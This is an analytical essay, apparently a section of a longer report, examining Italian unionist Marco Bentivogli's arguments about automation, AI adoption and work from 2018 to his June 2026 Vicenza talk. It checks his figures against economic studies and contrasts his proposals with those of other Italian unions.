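Bentivogli argued about automation under his own name before MISE chose him for the expert group, and he continued after he left the union in 2020. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2019 Proposals or on the choice of Turin for I3A. His own views on AI appear in interviews, books, articles and, most recently, a talk in Vicenza in June 2026.

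### The case against technophobia

In a June 2018 FIRSTonline interview (*Bentivogli*), he said it was time to say "enough" to technophobia. Asked whether robots endangered factory jobs, he answered "absolutely not", arguing that technology had always created more work than it eliminated. He also saw an "anti-industrial sentiment" in the programme of the new government, which appointed him to the expert group a few months later.

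He supported the claim about jobs by pointing to South Korea, Japan and Germany, which used a great deal of technology and had unemployment of around 3%, so he blamed Italy's weak hiring on poor investment and a lack of industrial culture. The comparison is thin evidence, because it shows only that a country can have many robots and little unemployment. Those countries differ from Italy in many other ways, and Italy itself ranked second in Europe for robots installed in 2017 while more than 10% of its workforce was unemployed.

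His evidence from the shop floor was better. FIM-CISL had studied workers in Fiat Chrysler plants with the Turin Polytechnic, and found that they wanted work that engaged their minds more. Many competed to try new systems. Some assembly lines now raised, lowered and rotated the car to suit the worker's build, which reduced back strain and increased output. But a study like this covers only people still working in the plant, so it can't show what happened to anyone who had lost their job.

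Bentivogli also criticised his own side, the unions. When Fiat began to introduce new technology in 2006, he said, the union did not get involved, because it trusted a 1971 agreement that let a delegate be present while company technicians timed the work. The new factory had made that agreement useless. He thought unions needed new forms of bargaining to have any say in how companies used technology.

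He expanded the argument into a book, *Contrordine compagni* (roughly "Change of orders, comrades"), which Rizzoli published in 2019 with the subtitle "handbook of resistance to technophobia". According to *Lavoro e industria, Bentivogli contro il catastrofismo dei tecnofobi*, he retells an old joke in the introduction: the factory of the future has two employees, a man to feed the dog and a dog to stop the man touching anything. Bentivogli thought this was half the truth, because the future was not fixed and people could govern the change or let it overwhelm them.

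He also distinguished "4.0" factories from earlier automation. Robots were already building the Fiat Ritmo at Cassino in 1978, but a 4.0 factory connects its machines to one another and to the outside world. Italy had only small experiments with such factories. He called the combination of Industry 4.0, blockchain and AI humanity's "second leap forward", after the steam engine.

Bentivogli never quite reconciled two of his arguments. The reassurance that technology has always created work depends on the new technology being fairly similar to earlier machines. But if it breaks with the past, because it extends people's minds where steam extended their muscles, the history of those machines is a poor guide to what it will do to jobs.

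In Adecco Group's June 2019 interview about the book *Contrordine compagni*, Bentivogli said the 4.0 economy would create 133 million jobs in five years and eliminate 75 million. He credited the figures to the OECD, but they match the World Economic Forum's 2018 report on the future of jobs, which extrapolated from a survey of large employers. The Forum's later estimate, which Draghi's government quoted in 2021, was 97 million new jobs and 85 million lost. The expected net gain had dropped from 58 million to 12 million, though the two forecasts cover different periods.

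Bentivogli (2019) was more careful in an essay for a philosophy yearbook. He rejected both "post-Luddite hysteria" and the hyper-optimism of people who see only a wonderful future, and treated them as mirror images. He wrote that a thing need not be done just because it can be, and that society risked investing too much in artificial intelligence and too little in human intelligence. The essay comes closer than anything else he wrote in these years to the expert group's request for AI that complements people.

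### From the Rome Call to ChatGPT

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. According to Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The call*, the signatories committed themselves to "request" the development of AI that serves every person and respects human dignity, under the name "algorethics". This was a statement of principle, and promising to request something is a weak commitment. No trade union was among these first signatories.

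Bentivogli's curriculum vitae lists him as a member of the Academy's group that developed the document. His own account is the only evidence for this, and it doesn't show what he contributed. The claim is plausible because Paolo Benanti, one of the Call's main promoters, had sat with him on the expert group, and Bentivogli had written a paper on the future of work for another pontifical academy in October 2019. Catholic social teaching also appears throughout his writing on technology, from the quotations of Pope Francis in the 2019 book to the last slide in Vicenza, which cites Leo XIV's first encyclical.

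In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month. Bentivogli responded with an article in the newspaper *Il Foglio*, summarised in FIRSTonline's *AI cambierà anche il mondo del lavoro*. He proposed a new kind of worker, the "operAI" (a pun on *operai*, Italian for factory workers), who would specialise in using, monitoring and maintaining AI systems. Their main skill would be giving the right instructions and asking the right questions.

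He again cited a large figure, saying that at least 80% of American workers would see their profession altered. The figure probably comes from a 2023 paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. They made the much weaker estimate that around 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

Bentivogli accepted the need to protect data and workers' rights but wanted regulations that companies could realistically follow. He feared that Europe would fall too far behind if it blocked AI. He was commenting on ChatGPT and data protection law, so his remarks are weak evidence of his view of the EU's AI Act.

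Bentivogli and Giuliano Noci, a professor of strategy at the Politecnico di Milano, published a manifesto in *Il Sole 24 Ore* on 1 December 2025. They warned manufacturers that AI could not use experts' knowledge and practical skills until someone digitised them. Noci called European regulation a "straitjacket" in *AI, the big match for manufacturing*, an interview about the manifesto in the trade magazine Ambiente Cucina. He was speaking alone and quoting his own editorial, so the view may not be Bentivogli's.

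### The Vicenza talk: AI as an alibi

In *L'AI salverà la manifattura italiana*, a set of twelve slides from a talk in Vicenza on 18 June, Bentivogli (2026) asked whether AI would save Italian manufacturing. The slides are the fullest statement of his current position and reuse much of the manifesto.

Bentivogli also accused companies of using AI as an alibi for restructuring, which let them justify job cuts and erased managers' responsibility. He made the charge under the deliberately ungrammatical heading "Ha stata l'AI" (something like "it were AI what done it"), followed by "if only!" It fits another of his books, *Licenziate i padroni* ("Fire the bosses"), in which he attacks managers who put on a show of equality and then exercise power much as they always did.

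The slides give no evidence that AI is an alibi for job cuts, but a paper published by the Bank of Italy in the same month offers some. Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues (2026), in *L’adozione dell’intelligenza artificiale*, followed about 900 Italian firms from 2022 to 2026 and compared those that adopted AI with similar firms that had not yet adopted it. They found no systematic effect on employment, revenue per worker or investment. The period is short, and growing firms may adopt AI first, which could hide some losses. A particular company may well have replaced people with software, but large job cuts caused by AI don't yet show up in the Italian averages.

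### How far behind is Italy?

Bentivogli saw slow adoption as the main problem. He said that 8.2% of Italian firms used AI, compared with an EU average of 13.5%. He blamed poor data, processes, skills and governance rather than a shortage of technology.

Those figures are for 2024. In 2025, the share of Italian firms with at least ten employees using AI doubled to 16.4%, according to Istat, Italy's statistics office. Eurostat's EU average rose to 20%, so the gap narrowed from 5.3 percentage points to 3.6. The gap with Germany was much wider, at almost ten points, according to Bellomarini and colleagues. In the Bank of Italy's own survey, which covers firms with at least 20 workers, the share reached 32% at the start of 2026.

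Only 5% of the firms in that survey used AI intensively, a figure that would have supported Bentivogli's argument better than the ones he chose. Many firms have tried the tools, but few have reorganised their work around them. The low rate of intensive use also complicates the idea that Italy is unusually slow, because in 2025 intensive use of generative AI was below 4% in Germany and Spain too. Those countries led Italy mainly in experiments and limited uses.

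His account of the causes holds up fairly well. Firms named lack of skills as the biggest obstacle, and also cited badly integrated data and weak organisation. They complained of legal uncertainty too, which is missing from his slides. The productivity gains remain unproven. About 70% of the firms using AI told the Bank that it had not yet affected their labour productivity, though half expected a gain within three years. He claims in his slides, without citing a source, that Italy loses more than two points of productivity a year to its digital delay. The simulations reviewed by the Bank's economists suggest that AI might add between 0.2 and 1.1 points a year over a decade.

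### A factory that stops forgetting

Bentivogli proposed the "cognitive factory", which he defined as a factory that stops forgetting. A digital factory collects data, and an automated one carries out decisions. A cognitive factory would also learn, by turning every fault, stoppage, adjustment and operator's hunch into knowledge others could reuse.

When a machine starts to vibrate, an ordinary sensor reports the vibration. In the cognitive factory, the system would explain why the machine was wearing out and when to intervene, and an AI assistant would guide the repair using manuals, past jobs and what experienced maintenance workers had taught it. A "digital twin", a simulation of the production line, would let engineers test a new speed or recipe before trying it on the real one.

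Tonelli (2025), an engineer at the University of Genoa, had used the term a year earlier in a text published by The Innovation Group, whose advisory board Bentivogli had joined in 2017. Tonelli's conditions were that every decision be explainable, that a human answer for every choice, and that knowledge pass from processes to people as well as the other way round.

Bentivogli's slides are less clear about what workers get. He wanted the know-how of expert operators to become "the company's heritage" instead of staying with a few people. This is attractive to a company, especially when its best people are near retirement. The offer is mixed for operators, because know-how that only they have gives the company a reason to keep them and pay them properly, and it is worth less once the company has a copy. The slides mention no payment for the know-how, no share in the gains and no agreement with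 a union before the recording starts.

They also include a quality system that would trace each defect to the batch, temperature, supplier, setting and operator. This would help find the cause of a fault, but it can also be used to monitor individual workers, which the expert group had warned about in 2019. Bentivogli expected people to do less repetitive checking and more interpretation and design. Fondazione Di Vittorio (2026), the research foundation of CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, was more pessimistic about AI in factories and put the first results of its inquiry under the heading "the intensification of work: workers as robots".

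### Six priorities, most of them familiar

The talk ended with six proposals for policy. Most have a recognisable ancestor in the text that Bentivogli signed seven years earlier.

| Priority in Vicenza, June 2026 | Closest match in the 2019 Proposals |
|---|---|
| An independent "pivot" to coordinate technology transfer and open it to small firms | The technology-transfer company planned alongside I3A |
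| A campaign to alarm managers and owners into action | R15, an information campaign with local meetings |
| Supercomputing vouchers for small firms and a sovereign cloud | More national computing capacity |
| New funds for Transizione 5.0, the tax credit for digital and energy-saving investment | R50, longer tax relief on digital machinery |
| AI learning accounts for every worker, more technical education and an automatic tax credit for AI projects | R17, the personal learning account, and R13, AI courses at the higher technical institutes |
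| Young entrepreneurs to supply digital services to small firms | No close match among the proposals on work and skills |

The learning accounts are the most interesting of these, because nothing in the 2019 text connected the idea to Bentivogli in particular. By 2026 he was proposing it under his own name, with the same English term. In R17 the account was a record of skills, which would not by itself provide training. It is unclear from the slides whether his version would also hold money for courses, as the French one does. The slides do not mention the right to training, his signature cause since 2016. "For every worker" may be meant to imply it, but a right would also require someone to be responsible for honouring it.

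The technology-transfer body has changed more. The 2019 company would have served I3A, while the pivot would coordinate what Bentivogli called a hundred scattered actors. His dislike of this fragmentation is not new, since his curriculum vitae says he promoted InnovAction, a network of technology-transfer centres, in 2020. The obvious risk is that the pivot becomes one more scattered actor. AI4I (2026), the Turin institute, already describes itself as responsible for helping companies find uses for AI and build it into production. The slides contain no explanation of why AI4I couldn't do the job, or of what a new body would cost.

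Bentivogli had moved in a sensible direction on investment incentives. R50 attached no conditions about workers to the tax relief, whereas he now wanted Transizione 5.0 to depend on clear measures of productivity, emissions and skills. His automatic tax credit for AI projects moves away from such conditions. Bellomarini and colleagues advise against relying on loosely targeted subsidies. They prefer dedicated help for firms, specialised suppliers and easier access to computing, which resemble other items on his list. They also cite Schivardi and Schmitz (2020), who studied the earlier wave of computing and found that better management closed southern Europe's gap with Germany, while subsidies for technology or education did not. This finding supports Bentivogli's complaint about bosses but weakens the case for his tax credit.

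### "It does not invent"

Bentivogli sought to reassure the Vicenza audience about people's place alongside AI, calling AI versus humans a false dilemma. He said that AI relies on patterns and "does not invent, does not create", so intuition and innovation remain human.

This was already hard to defend in June. In May 2025 Google DeepMind had reported that its system AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solutions to several open mathematical problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's models went further and proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. An employer deciding whether to pay a designer or a researcher cares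 about the result, even if someone reserves the word "create" for beings with feelings or intentions. Bentivogli leaned toward that use of the word in 2019, when he wrote that algorithms have neither emotions nor instinct.

Results in mathematics don't show that a model can keep an old press running through a night shift. Much of what a good operator knows has never been written down, so no model could have learned it from text. This would have been a stronger argument for keeping people at the centre, and Bentivogli could have made it because he values that knowledge so highly. But the purpose of the cognitive factory is to write that knowledge down, which would weaken the argument.

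### Admirers, and a different answer from the unions

Press coverage of Bentivogli's ideas was mostly favourable. FIRSTonline's piece on the 2023 article called him "the most brilliant of the Italian trade unionists of the last decade" and blamed CISL's leadership for pushing him out, so the praise was partly a comment on union politics. ItalyPost liked *Fabbrica Futuro*, the book of factory reporting he wrote with Diodato Pirone, for showing readers real people at work, such as Silvia, who builds cars at Cassino almost without traditional tools. Independent reviews of *Contrordine compagni* are harder to find. Adecco Group judged it a successful explanation of technology for beginners, but as a staffing company it has an interest in optimistic accounts of a changing labour market.

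Other unions have taken a different position on AI, though not in reply to Bentivogli. In May 2025, CGIL told parliament in its *Audizione presso le Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025) that the bill behind Law 132/2025 delegated too much to the government, given how deeply AI would change work. In *Intervista dei sindacati sull’IA*, Sinopoli, Lai and Gennaro (2025) discussed how unions could shape new technology instead of just reacting to it. Bentivogli wanted much the same in 2018, but his Vicenza priorities give unions no role and don't address the AI Act or Law 132/2025.

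UIL, the third of the large confederations, went furthest. According to il Giornale's *Francesco Maria Gennaro, Uil* (2026), its head of AI, Francesco Maria Gennaro, called for a ban on "technological dismissals" on 2 December 2026. He also wanted a chapter on algorithms in the Workers' Statute, Italy's basic law on rights at work, and a change to the rules on dismissal for economic reasons, so that employers could not use AI as a pretext for firing people.

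Gennaro and Bentivogli therefore both suspect employers of using AI as a pretext for dismissals. Bentivogli shames the managers, while Gennaro would let a judge stop them. Shame does a company little harm, so a legal ban has more force, but it would be hard to enforce because an employer could cite falling orders instead of AI. Tighter rules on economic dismissals in general would deal with the pretext more directly.

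Gennaro was presenting a survey by the pollster Youtrend, in which 14% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect. Another 40% said it would depend on how AI was regulated, and only 16% said it would depend on training, the remedy Bentivogli has put first for a decade. UIL also wants shorter hours at the same pay, to share the gains from technology. Adecco Group quoted Bentivogli in 2019 saying this was "not a utopia", but his plans for 2026 don't include working hours.
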